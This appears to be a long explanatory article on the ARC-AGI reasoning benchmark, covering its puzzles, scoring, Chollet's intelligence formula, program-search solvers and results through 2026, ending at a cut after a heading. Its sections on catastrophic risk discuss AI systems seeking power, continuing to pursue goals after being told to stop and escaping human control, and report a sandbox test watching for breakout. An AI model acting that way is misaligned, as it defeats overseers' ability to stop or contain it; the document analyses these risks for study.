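# ARC benchmark results from 2019 to 2025 and what they show about dangerous capability

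## ARC puzzles and the question of danger

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of visual puzzles that test how well a person or computer program handles unfamiliar kinds of problems. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published it in November 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people can do this without practice. AI systems improved slowly for about five years, then quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were all publishing ARC results with their new models.

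The benchmark is now called ARC-AGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) to avoid confusion with the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety, and an unrelated quiz of school science questions, both also known as ARC. There are three versions. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and the harder ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) consist of static puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) consists of small interactive games without instructions.

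### A worked puzzle

The following example comes from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, a manual for people who want to build solvers. Each digit stands for a colour, and 0 is the empty background.

```
Example 1      Example 2      Example 3      Test

1 0    1 1     0 0    4 4     0 0    6 6     0 0    ? ?
0 0 →  1 1     4 0 →  4 4     6 0 →  6 6     0 8 →  ? ?
```

Every input has a single coloured cell, and every output is a grid of the same size filled with that cell's colour. The answer to the test is therefore a grid of four 8s.

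Colour 8 appears in none of the puzzle's examples, so a program that found the most similar example and copied its output would get the answer wrong. The examples also fit more than one rule. In all three, the coloured cell is in the left column, so "fill the grid with whatever colour is in the left column" also fits them. That rule fails on the test grid, where the left column is empty. The solver has to prefer the more natural rule, even though the examples don't require it.

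Real puzzles are larger. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes grids with up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours, and an average of 3.3 example pairs per puzzle. One puzzle requires the solver to complete a symmetrical pattern, another to extend a diagonal line until it bounces off an obstacle, and a third to count the shapes and pick out the most common. None of the puzzles requires language or facts about the world. Chollet assumed only the basic notions that small children already have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

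### Scoring, attempts and hidden puzzles

The solver chooses the size of the output grid and the colour of each cell, and gets credit only if the whole grid is exactly right. Some developers also track the share of correct cells to see whether their program is getting closer, but this does not count towards the official score, which for the first two versions is the percentage of puzzles solved. The median grid in the original collection measures nine cells by ten and can be coloured in 10<sup>90</sup> ways, so random guessing scores zero, compared with about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options.

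Chollet originally gave solvers three attempts at each test grid, to allow for slips and somewhat ambiguous puzzles. The limit is now two, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) explain in *ARC Prize 2024*, their report on that year's competition. In the puzzle above, a solver unsure which of the two rules was right could submit both answers and pass.

The benchmark is useful only if the puzzles are new to both the solver and its developers, who could otherwise write the solutions into the program, so the organisers withhold some of them. ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public training puzzles, which show the format, and 400 public evaluation puzzles, on which researchers can check their own work. Another 100 are semi-private and 100 are private. ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 training puzzles and 120 puzzles in each of the other sets, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page.

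The semi-private set exists for testing commercial models. A company such as OpenAI runs its models on its own computers, so testers have to send it the puzzles. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded in 2024 to run the benchmark, requires these companies to agree not to retain the data, but acknowledges in its testing policy that some puzzles may leak over time. ARC Prize does not send these companies the private set. It uses that set for the annual competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, and entries in the competition run without an internet connection.

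Keeping the puzzles secret does not remove every problem. Competitors had received roughly 10,000 scores on the ARC-AGI-1 private set by the end of 2024, and Chollet and colleagues point out that each score reveals a little about the hidden puzzles. Another problem is contamination, a rise in score that comes from training on the benchmark's puzzles or close copies of them. If the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones closely enough, training on the public ones can raise the score on both.

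### What the benchmark was for

Chollet objected that other tests measured skill at a particular task. He argued that with enough training data or built-in knowledge, a program can become very good at chess or a video game and still be unable to learn anything else. A person who plays chess well must have been able to learn it, since nobody is born knowing chess, and can probably learn other things as well. That inference doesn't hold for a program that became just as good through training data or built-in knowledge.

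He therefore wanted a test of learning itself, and defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains relative to the knowledge and experience it starts with. Each ARC puzzle follows its own rule and the solver gets only a handful of examples, so practice should help very little. People did well from the start. Two testers who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every puzzle.

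### The scores from 2020 to 2026

The table below lists the main results. The competition scores for 2020 to 2024 come from the first report by Chollet and colleagues, and the 2025 competition and Gemini results come from their second. The figures for OpenAI's o3 come from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced the second version of the benchmark, and from an Effective Altruism Forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest competition. The ARC-AGI-3 scores for March and July come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and those for September come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

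| Year | System | Version and set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | icecuber (competition winner) | ARC-AGI-1, private | 20% |
| 2023 | MindsAI (competition team) | ARC-AGI-1, private | 33% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 5% |
| 2024 | MindsAI | ARC-AGI-1, private | 55.5% |
| 2024 | o3, preview | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 76%; 88% with more computation |
| 2025 | o3, as released (medium setting) | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 53% |
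| 2025 | o3, as released (medium setting) | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | at most 3% |
| 2025 | NVARC (competition winner) | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24% |
| 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 31%; 54% with added software |
| 2026 (March) | best verified model at launch | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | 0.51% |
| 2026 (July) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | 7.78% |
| 2026 (September) | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | 62.7%; 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features |
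| 2026 (December) | Fields Model (competition winner) | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% |

A high ARC score means little without the version and the year, because the versions are not all scored the same way and a score on one does not carry over to the next. An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions the system needed compared with people who were new to the game. Zeng and colleagues explain that 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The released o3 solved about half of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and almost none of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, although the format had not changed.

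Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes a model its observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. In ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. With a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, its score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%. According to Faisal, in December 2026 the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% on the standard harness, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

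High scores no longer require a leading company's model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the ARC-AGI-2 competition's public leaderboard using a freely available Chinese model. The system ran offline for twelve hours on four modest graphics processors. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices, none of them decisive on its own.

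### What an argument for catastrophic risk needs

People who argue that AI could cause a catastrophe typically claim that some present or future system has skills that could do severe harm, can use them without a person guiding each step, and works towards something that people do not want. A benchmark result could bear on any of these claims or on none, so it helps to consider each one separately.

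A dangerous capability is a skill that would let a system, or a person using it, cause severe harm. Examples include breaking into the computers that run a power grid and designing a biological weapon. Someone who wants to do harm can supply the aim and much of the planning, so an AI system may need only the skill to be dangerous through misuse.

Autonomy is the ability to complete a long task without human direction. A model that can find a flaw in software but needs an expert to set up the search and decide what to do next has a dangerous capability but little autonomy. To do the whole job alone, it would have to track its progress over hours or days, notice its mistakes, and try another approach when one failed.

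Goal pursuit is a tendency to work towards an outcome in different situations and despite obstacles, even if nobody asked for that outcome. A program can solve a puzzle for its user and stop without having this tendency. The worry is about a system that would keep working towards some goal after its user had told it to stop. Some theorists expect capable systems to seek power because it would help them achieve almost any goal. An argument that AI could escape human control depends on the claim that systems will pursue goals in this way, as well as on the claims about skill and autonomy.

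Unlike the other two, goal pursuit is a propensity, which means what a system tends to do when it has the choice. A test of a locksmith's skill can show that he is able to open his neighbours' front doors, but not whether he does. One success proves an ability, but identifying a propensity requires observing how a system behaves on many occasions when it could have done otherwise.

The first two versions of ARC offer very few such occasions. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, the model receives a puzzle and returns a grid, with no tools and no further steps. ARC-AGI-3 does involve acting, and players must work out what counts as winning, but the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) in which to write its own code for the games, the testers saw no evidence that it tried to break out. This observation about propensity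 came from watching the model, and the score would not have revealed it.

The question is whether a higher ARC score is evidence of dangerous capability, of autonomy or of goal pursuit. A score *S* is evidence that a system has a property *D* if systems with the property are more likely to reach that score than systems without it, that is, if P(*S* | *D*) is greater than P(*S* | not *D*). The larger the ratio between the two probabilities, the stronger the evidence. If harmless systems are just as likely as dangerous ones to reach a score, the score is not evidence of whether a system is dangerous.

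Some harmless systems score well on ARC. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the top paper award in the 2025 competition, has only 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Chollet and colleagues put its accuracy at 45% on ARC-AGI-1, not far below the 53% of the released o3, though the two figures may not come from the same set of puzzles. The model only turns grids into other grids, so it could not carry out a request to attack a power station. An ARC score is therefore weak evidence of danger without information about the system that earned it. It may be stronger evidence for general-purpose models, since whatever makes such a model better at unfamiliar puzzles might also make it better at unfamiliar computer systems. Finding out whether it does requires results on both kinds of test for the same models.

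In 2019, Chollet listed among ARC's weaknesses that nobody had established its validity, which psychologists define as how well a test predicts performance on other tasks. He expected a program that solved ARC at a human level to be useful for a wide range of human tasks, but he called this "highly speculative" and recalled the hope in the 1970s that progress in chess would bring progress in thinking generally. He proposed waiting until working solvers existed and then measuring what else they could do.

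## How ARC defines intelligence, and who sets the goal

Chollet designed ARC around a definition of intelligence based on learning. Under this definition, someone else chooses the task and decides what counts as success, so an ARC score provides limited evidence about a system's own goals.

### Skill and learning

Chollet wrote that developers can "buy" as much skill at a task as they like, through built-in knowledge or unlimited training data.

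A chess program could store positions along with a good move for each, and for a new position play the move stored with the most similar one. It would play terribly with a thousand stored positions, but well with enough of them, because almost every new position would have a close match. Its way of learning, which is to store whatever it receives, would be no better than before.

Chollet's real-world example was OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. It had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of games. When OpenAI let the public play against it, non-champions found strategies that reliably beat it within days.

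A person who plays decent chess after fifty games has higher skill-acquisition efficiency than a program that needs fifty million games to reach the same level. If engineers hand-code all of a program's chess knowledge, its good play reflects their intelligence, since they did the learning.

### How a system learns a task

Chollet's model has three parts: a task, an intelligent system and a skill program. The skill program is a procedure for one task, and the intelligent system is whatever writes that procedure. In the puzzle about filling a grid with the colour of its only coloured cell, learning would go like this:

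1. The intelligent system writes a first skill program, perhaps "copy the input grid".
2. The task presents a situation, such as the input grid from the first example.
3. The skill program responds with an output grid.
4. The task's scoring function gives the response a score and returns feedback, which may reveal the score fully or only in part. Here the feedback is the correct output grid.
5. The intelligent system uses the feedback to update itself, then writes a better skill program.

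These steps repeat until training ends. The last skill program then responds to new situations in an evaluation, without further input from the intelligent system. The evaluation score is the measure of skill.

Real ARC solvers receive all the example pairs at once, and some never write down a rule. *PotARCin* (2026), which tests whether solvers can reuse the rules they infer, applies the same model by treating the examples as the experience and the inferred rule as the skill.

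### The formula

Chollet's formula for the intelligence *I* of a system is an average over a set of tasks, which he calls the scope:

```
I = average over tasks [ ω · θ · Σ p · GD / (P + E) ]
```

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The level of skill that counts as sufficient on the task |
| ω | A weight that makes different tasks comparable, so that ω · θ is the value of reaching that level |
| Σ, p | A sum over the possible courses of training (curricula) that bring the system to that level, each multiplied by its probability p |
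| GD | Generalisation difficulty: how far the task goes beyond the training |
| P | Priors: what the system knew about the task at the start |
| E | Experience: what it has since received that was relevant and new |

A second version of the formula replaces the fixed level θ with the best skill that the system can reach.

GD, P and E are amounts of information. Chollet measured them with algorithmic complexity, written H, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. H(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that produces a when it has b to work from. If S is the shortest skill program that reaches the required level, then:

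```
P  = [ H(S) − H(S | system at start) ] / H(S)
E  = Σ [ H(S | system) − H(S | system, new data) ] / H(S)
GD = H(S | training solution, system at start) / H(S)
```

P is the fraction of the solution that the system already has when training begins. E is the sum, over the steps of training, of how much each new piece of data shortens the remaining work. Data that the system already knows or that is irrelevant to the task adds nothing to E.

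The "training solution" in the last line is the shortest program that handles every training situation perfectly. GD is the fraction of S that this program and the system's starting knowledge leave unexplained. (Chollet describes GD as the fraction "explained by" the training solution, but his formula gives the unexplained fraction, which is also what his argument needs.) If an exam repeats the practice questions word for word, memorised answers are enough to pass, and GD is zero. GD is high if the exam requires a method that the practice questions did not.

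Suppose two systems solve the same puzzle, whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. System A starts with 50 bits of the solution and receives another 200 in training. System B starts with 400 and receives another 600. For simplicity, assume there is one possible curriculum, success is worth 1, and GD is 0.5 for both systems.

| System | Result | P | E | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | solved | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.5 / 0.25 = 2 |
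| B | solved | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.5 / 1.00 = 0.5 |

By this measure A is four times as intelligent as B, although a benchmark that counts only solved puzzles would rank them equal. The full formula would probably widen the gap, because B's extra knowledge at the start would also lower its GD. A system that started with the entire solution would have a GD of zero and get no credit for intelligence, however often it solved the puzzle.

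Nobody can calculate these values for a real system. Gurevich (2024) points out in *On a measure of intelligence* that no computer program can work out H in general, or even approximate it to within a fixed margin. The result also depends on the programming language. Gurevich takes a case where GD is 1/100 and switches to a language in which every program is a million units longer. GD becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, so a task that required hardly any generalisation now seems to require almost the maximum.

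Testers could avoid that problem by agreeing on a language in advance, but H would still be impossible to compute. Gurevich doesn't think this matters much, because Chollet's approach does not really rest on the mathematics. He likes the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency but doubts that it covers everything people mean by intelligence. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, whom Gurevich consulted, asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model was supposed to represent.

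### Core knowledge

Since he could not measure priors exactly, Chollet tried to design puzzles that would require the same ones of everybody. He chose core knowledge, a term from developmental psychology for what people are born with or pick up very early in childhood. Following the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others, he divided it into four areas:

- Objects: cells that touch or share a colour can form a single thing, which still exists when something else covers part of it. Objects can also affect each other by contact, as when a line bounces off a wall.
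- Number: people can count small quantities, compare them, and add or subtract. The quantities in the puzzles mostly stay below about ten.
- Geometry: this includes lines, symmetry, rotation, changes of size, and the difference between inside and outside.
- Agents and goals: some things act on purpose. Someone who sees one dot follow another around a screen may conclude that the first is chasing and the second is running away.

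Nothing moves in an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, so Chollet thought solvers might not strictly need the ideas about agents and goals. He still expected these ideas to help, because people often see the two grids of a pair as the start and end of a deliberate action, such as cleaning up a damaged picture.

These ideas help a solver recognise goals in other things. A child can understand that a cartoon fox wants a chicken without wanting one too, and a program can likewise use the concept of a goal to predict a grid without having a goal of its own.

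### What the score leaves out

ARC's designers fixed several terms of the formula by choosing the puzzles, counting only an exactly correct grid as success, weighting every puzzle equally and showing every solver the same examples. They cannot observe what a solver knew beforehand. Core knowledge is a reasonable guess for a person who has never seen ARC, but a large language model has learned far more. Chollet accepted that measuring priors completely was impractical, and asked test designers to state which ones they assume. He also listed ARC's failure to quantify generalisation as one of its weaknesses.

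Recent models have probably seen a lot of ARC data. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's technical report on the third version of the benchmark, describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The testers gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or saying which colours the numbers stood for. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours that ARC uses.

The report also explains how a developer could go much further by having a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then training it on the successful reasoning. Repeating this enough times could produce millions of practice puzzles. According to Chollet and colleagues, competitors already had access to 400,000 additional ARC-like puzzles in 2024.

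Chollet's formula adds priors and experience together in the denominator, so it makes little difference which of the two this preparation counts as. More preparation makes the denominator larger, so it can raise a model's ARC score while lowering its intelligence as Chollet defines it.

A higher score could therefore mean that a model has become a better learner or that it has had more practice. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked whether o3's success was evidence of intelligence or showed that ARC was of limited use for measuring it. The answer also matters for judging danger, since a model that had only practised on a million coloured grids might have improved at little else.

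Some newer measures come closer to the original idea of efficiency. *Continual-ARC* (2026) gives a solver a budget of feedback for each task and scores the solver by how much it uses, as Chollet suggested for an interactive version of ARC. For the games in the third version, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) redefined efficiency as the rate at which a player turns information from its surroundings into behaviour, which testers can estimate by counting moves. ARC Prize also reports cost per task as a stand-in for efficiency, which covers the computation used to answer. None of these measures shows how much the model had learned before the test.

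### Where the goal comes from

In Chollet's model, the scoring function is part of the task, and the intelligent system has no say in it. Whoever runs the test also chooses the scope, the required level of skill and the value of each task. The system is supposed to produce a skill program that will score well, but Chollet added: "We do not attempt to model why the IS should pursue this goal." (IS stands for intelligent system.)

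A system with no goals of its own could therefore get the highest possible score. Imagine a program that tests short rules one after another on the example pairs until one fits, as its programmers told it to, then prints that rule's answer and halts. If it solved every puzzle from a few examples and very little built-in knowledge, the formula would give it an excellent rating, especially since the formula has no term for the amount of computation.

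If a second system had the same priors, experience and results but also wanted to escape from the computer it runs on, it would get the same rating, because no term in the formula depends on what a system wants. Systems that pursue goals may still score higher on ARC than systems that do not, but that would be a discovery about the systems people build, since it does not follow from the definition.

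Chollet discusses an older definition in which goals are more prominent. In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed about 70 published definitions of intelligence into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Chollet found two ideas in it, skill at achieving goals and the ability to adapt to many environments, and thought AI research had paid too little attention to adaptation. In Legg and Hutter's mathematical version, too, the agent does not choose its goal, because its rewards come from the environment.

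Chollet's paper includes "flexibility" among the abilities that AI research should aim for. By this he meant handling a broad range of tasks and environments without further human intervention, including situations the developers had not foreseen. His examples were a fully self-driving car and a household robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Such a robot would need a good deal of autonomy, but someone else would give it the goal of making coffee.

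In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compares several definitions of artificial general intelligence and finds that Chollet's does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals. Aguilera Briones notes that the definition also does not specify whether good performance in response to a prompt is enough.

The neuroscientist and businessman Jeff Hawkins, whom Gurevich quotes, goes further than Chollet. He holds that an intelligent machine needs a model of the world but no human-like instincts, and that we would have to "go out of our way to design in motivations". This is a prediction about how machines will turn out, which a definition of intelligence cannot establish.

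The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives a reason to doubt it, arguing that systems which act on their own and learn how to learn will be more intelligent and efficient than systems that only do calculations for people. Efficient learning usually involves some direction. For example, a person stuck on a hard ARC puzzle might first look for a line of symmetry, then check whether the colours swap sides. A system that can choose what to examine next should learn more from each step than one that can't. If so, developers who want efficient learners will tend to build systems that pursue goals, even though Chollet's definition does not require them to.

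But a subgoal inside a puzzle ends with the puzzle. A solver that has found the line of symmetry in one puzzle would gain no points by pursuing that aim in the next. ARC measures learning within a single episode, as *Continual-ARC* points out, so a solver does not need to carry anything over. The kind of goal pursuit that matters for catastrophic risk would outlast any one puzzle. Even in ARC-AGI-3, where players must work out what counts as winning, the standard prompt includes the sentence "Your goal is to win."

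This reply is about what the test requires, but training can also produce traits the test doesn't require. A developer who rewarded a model for persisting with thousands of difficult puzzles might make it more persistent in other tasks too.

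## Program search and the results up to 2024

The first systems to make progress on ARC generated many candidate programs and kept those that reproduced the worked examples, a method called program search. Until late 2023, neural networks that predicted the answer grid directly scored close to zero.

### Searching for a rule

Suppose a programmer gives a solver three operations. *Mirror* swaps left and right, *flip* swaps top and bottom, and *drop* lets every coloured cell fall to the bottom of its column. The solver then receives this invented puzzle:

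```
Example 1            Example 2            Test

3 0 0     0 0 0      0 4 7     0 0 0      6 0 0     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 3      0 0 0  →  7 4 0      0 2 0  →  ? ? ?
```

The solver first tries each operation alone. Mirror leaves the 3 in the top row, and the other two leave it on the left, so all three fail on the first example. The solver then tries the nine ordered pairs. Five fail, including mirror followed by mirror, which changes nothing. The other four, which combine mirror with flip or drop in either order, reproduce both examples.

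On the test grid these four programs give two different answers:

```
mirror and flip      mirror and drop

0 2 0                0 0 0
0 0 6                0 2 6
```

Flip and drop both fit the examples because every coloured cell there starts in the top row, where the two have the same effect. They give different answers on the test input, but the solver has two attempts and can submit both. With more than two candidate answers, it would need a way to choose, such as preferring the shortest program or the most common answer.

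A solver can't find a rule that its operations can't express. If the puzzle had also required changing a colour, this solver would have searched forever. Programmers therefore add more operations, but each addition makes the search larger. With *n* operations there are *n*<sup>*L*</sup> programs of *L* steps. The table shows the growth for 142 operations, the number in the solver that won the 2020 competition. It assumes that any operation can follow any other and that a computer tests a million programs per second.

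| Steps | Programs | Time for one puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | less than a millisecond |
| 2 | 20,164 | 0.02 seconds |
| 3 | 2,863,288 | 3 seconds |
| 4 | 407 million | 7 minutes |
| 5 | 58 billion | 16 hours |
| 6 | 8.2 trillion | 95 days |

A good solver can skip some of this work, for example by discarding a program that produces the same grid as an earlier one. But each extra step multiplies the number of possible programs, so brute force works best on puzzles with short solutions.

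### The contests of 2020 to 2023

More than 900 teams entered the first ARC competition, which Kaggle hosted in spring 2020. The winner, who competed as icecuber, scored 20.6% on the private set, according to Chollet and colleagues. Ferré (2021) explains in *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* that the winning solver searched for chains of grid transformations, drawn from a hand-made set of 142. It failed two of the three puzzles that *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2022) uses to illustrate the benchmark, though all three are simple for people. Afterwards, icecuber wrote, "I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI."

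ARC Prize later ran the same solver on two other sets of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where it scored 39% on the public evaluation set but only 17% on the semi-private set. One likely reason is that icecuber had looked at the public evaluation puzzles while designing the solver. The public puzzles also seem easier.

Ferré's program described puzzles more as a person might. It represented each grid as a stack of objects on a background and looked for the description that compressed the examples most. After a year of development, it solved 29 of the 400 training puzzles and 6 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles, in 30 seconds each. It gave readable explanations for its answers, but brute-force search solved far more puzzles.

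Chollet and Lab42, a nonprofit AI laboratory in Davos, ran two further contests called ARCathons in 2022 and 2023. The record rose slowly, through roughly 28% and 31%, and stood at 33% when ARC Prize 2024 opened in June 2024. By then program search had a rival method. The team MindsAI had taken first place in the 2023 ARCathon with a neural network that predicted grids directly, as its members Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman recount in *Don’t throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025).

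### When language models wrote the programs

Large language models did badly when they had to produce the answer grid themselves. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored close to 0%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024, after OpenAI had spent four years training ever larger models on more data. A hand-built solver from 2020 scored more than three times as high as GPT-4o on the same puzzles.

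The same models did much better when they wrote programs. The figures below come from ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* and the ARC Prize (2024) announcement of that year's winners.

| System | Method | Public evaluation | Semi-private |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | predicts the grid | 9% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | predicts the grid | 21% | 14% |
| icecuber | searches hand-made operations | 39% | 17% |
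| Greenblatt, with GPT-4o | writes Python programs | 42% | 43% |
| Berman, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | writes and evolves Python programs | 58.5% | 53.6% |

Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built his system in about six days. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, describes how it worked:

1. The software showed GPT-4o the puzzle as images and as text, along with examples of careful reasoning about other puzzles.
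2. GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 Python programs, each an attempt at the rule.
3. The software ran them on the worked examples. If few of them passed, it picked the 12 most promising failures and showed GPT-4o what each had produced. GPT-4o then wrote about 3,000 corrected versions.
4. The software ran the successful programs on the test grid and submitted the three most common answers.

This version solved 50% of a sample of 100 public evaluation puzzles, or 48% with two attempts instead of three. The version that ARC Prize tested wrote about 2,000 programs per puzzle and scored 43% on the semi-private set.

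Python can express any rule a computer can follow, so the space of possible programs is far larger than with 142 fixed operations. The search was feasible because GPT-4o was given the examples and wrote plausible programs. Greenblatt pointed out that 6,000 random Python programs would not have worked.

Without the corrections, the score was 37%, and Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% without them would have taken 100,000 first attempts per puzzle. Each doubling of first attempts added about three percentage points. With his best prompt, 2,048 programs gave 34%. If the trend had continued, reaching 85% would have taken another 17 doublings, or about 268 million programs per puzzle. In *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize likewise estimated that it would take more than 100 million, and judged this impractical.

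Greenblatt first called the 50% a record, comparing it with 34%, which he believed was the best score on the private set. Commenters replied that the earlier record-holder had also scored over 50% on the public puzzles, and Greenblatt agreed that he would not have made the claim if he had known.

Chollet and Greenblatt also disagreed about what the result meant. Chollet had argued that language models do not learn anything new while answering. Greenblatt thought GPT-4o must have learned something from the examples in its prompt, because its guesses were so close. Chollet classed the system as program search guided by a neural network, and he had long recommended such guidance to keep the search manageable. Both descriptions fit the system. GPT-4o supplied good guesses, but the system had to generate thousands and use ordinary software to discard the bad ones.

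Jeremy Berman, a software entrepreneur, put more of the effort into correcting programs. His system is an early example of a refinement loop, a procedure that repeatedly proposes an answer, gets feedback on it and revises it. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Berman compares it to biological evolution. Claude wrote a first generation of Python functions, and the software ranked them by how many example grids they got completely right, then by how many individual cells they got right. The software put the best functions, called "parents", into new prompts and asked Claude to improve them. This continued for up to four generations and 500 functions per puzzle.

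The whole population could converge on the same partial solution. If 30 functions solved the first two examples and only one solved the third, keeping the top ten would discard the only function that captured what was different about the third example. Berman therefore added prompts that combined several parents, including, where possible, at least one that solved each example.

To test whether the generations helped, he ran two versions on 60 training puzzles, allowing each version 200 requests to Claude per puzzle. The version with a single generation of 200 functions solved 42 puzzles, and the version with four generations of 50 solved 45. That difference could easily be chance. Better evidence is that 19 of the 45 solutions came from the second generation or later.

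### Writing the rule or predicting the grid

*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of using a neural network. Induction means writing a program that explains the examples and then running it on the test input. Transduction means predicting the test output directly, without stating a rule.

The researchers started with 100 handwritten programs, each of which solved one training puzzle and could generate new grids for it. A language model recombined these into about 100,000 new puzzles. The researchers trained two copies of the same small language model on them, one to write the programs and the other to predict the grids. The two solved similar numbers of public evaluation puzzles, but each failed on most of the puzzles the other solved. Retraining from different random starting points had little effect on this pattern,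 so chance does not explain it.

Programs did better at counting and at rules that combine several ideas, while direct prediction did better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. A program that counts objects works equally well for three or seven, but "mostly horizontal" is easy to see and awkward to define in code, especially for ragged shapes. In 2025 Berman replaced Python with plain-English instructions that a language model carried out. He reports in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that this method scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at $8.42 per puzzle, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

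The two methods also fail differently. A solver can check a program against the examples but may find none that passes. Direct prediction always gives an answer, but the solver can't check it this way. Li and colleagues therefore tried induction first and used transduction when no program passed. With more training puzzles and computation, induction alone scored 38% on the public evaluation set, transduction alone 43%, and the combination 56.75%. About 9% of the programs that fitted the examples still gave a wrong answer on the test grid.

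A version small enough for the Kaggle competition scored only 19% on the private set. Its program-writing half scored 4%, because it could write only a few hundred programs per puzzle within the competition's limits.

### ARC Prize 2024 and the 81% ensemble

The 2024 competition drew 1,430 teams and 17,789 entries. MindsAI raised the record from 33% to 55.5%, but could not win a prize because it chose not to publish its code. A team called the ARChitects won first place with 53.5%, and the next two entries scored 40%. No team reached the 85% required for the grand prize.

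According to Chollet and colleagues, the best entries that used only induction or only transduction scored around 40%, and all the top scores came from entries that combined the two. Many of the strongest entries also used test-time training, which briefly updates a network's weights on the examples of a single puzzle.

In December 2024, while reporting the much higher scores of OpenAI's o3, ARC Prize disclosed that a large ensemble of low-cost Kaggle entries could score 81% on the private set. None of these entries came near that score alone, but an ensemble combines the answers of several solvers, so it can solve a puzzle that most of its members fail.

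The best 2024 entries relied on neural networks, so their results do not mean brute force could solve 81% of the puzzles. The 2020 competition provides a better estimate, because all its entries used some form of brute-force program search. Between them, the teams solved 49 of the 100 private puzzles. A real contestant could not have relied on combining their answers to reach that score, because they would not have known which team's answer to submit. But brute force could now solve more puzzles, because computers have become faster and programmers could add more operations. ARC Prize thought that anyone with a data centre could solve ARC-AGI-1 by exhaustive search over a small language of grid operations. It concluded that a large share of the puzzles provided little evidence about general intelligence, and set out to replace them in ARC-AGI-2.

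### What the solvers could do besides ARC

The brute-force solvers of 2020 solved about half of ARC-AGI-1. Like the Tiny Recursive Model, they could only turn grids into other grids, so they posed no danger.

ARC scores can be a poor guide to dangerous capability even for general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because a score can rise without any change to the model. Greenblatt raised GPT-4o's score on the semi-private puzzles from 5% to 43% with prompts and software he had written for coloured grids. His work made the model no more useful to someone planning a cyberattack.

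His general method could be useful elsewhere, though. Generating thousands of attempts works whenever a computer can easily tell which ones succeeded. This is true of parts of hacking, since an attacker can often run a piece of code to see whether it breaks into a test machine, but a computer can't easily check whether a message would persuade an official to hand over a password. Berman thought ARC was unusual because solutions are so easy to verify. Greenblatt warned that this kind of effort could raise ARC scores without helping much on more realistic tasks, and preferred tests of whether AI systems can do the work of research scientists and engineers.

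Neither system needed much autonomy. In Berman's system, ordinary software chose which functions to keep and wrote the next prompt, while Claude answered one request at a time. Once any function solved all the examples, the software ran the best two functions on the test grid and stopped.

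## Test-time training

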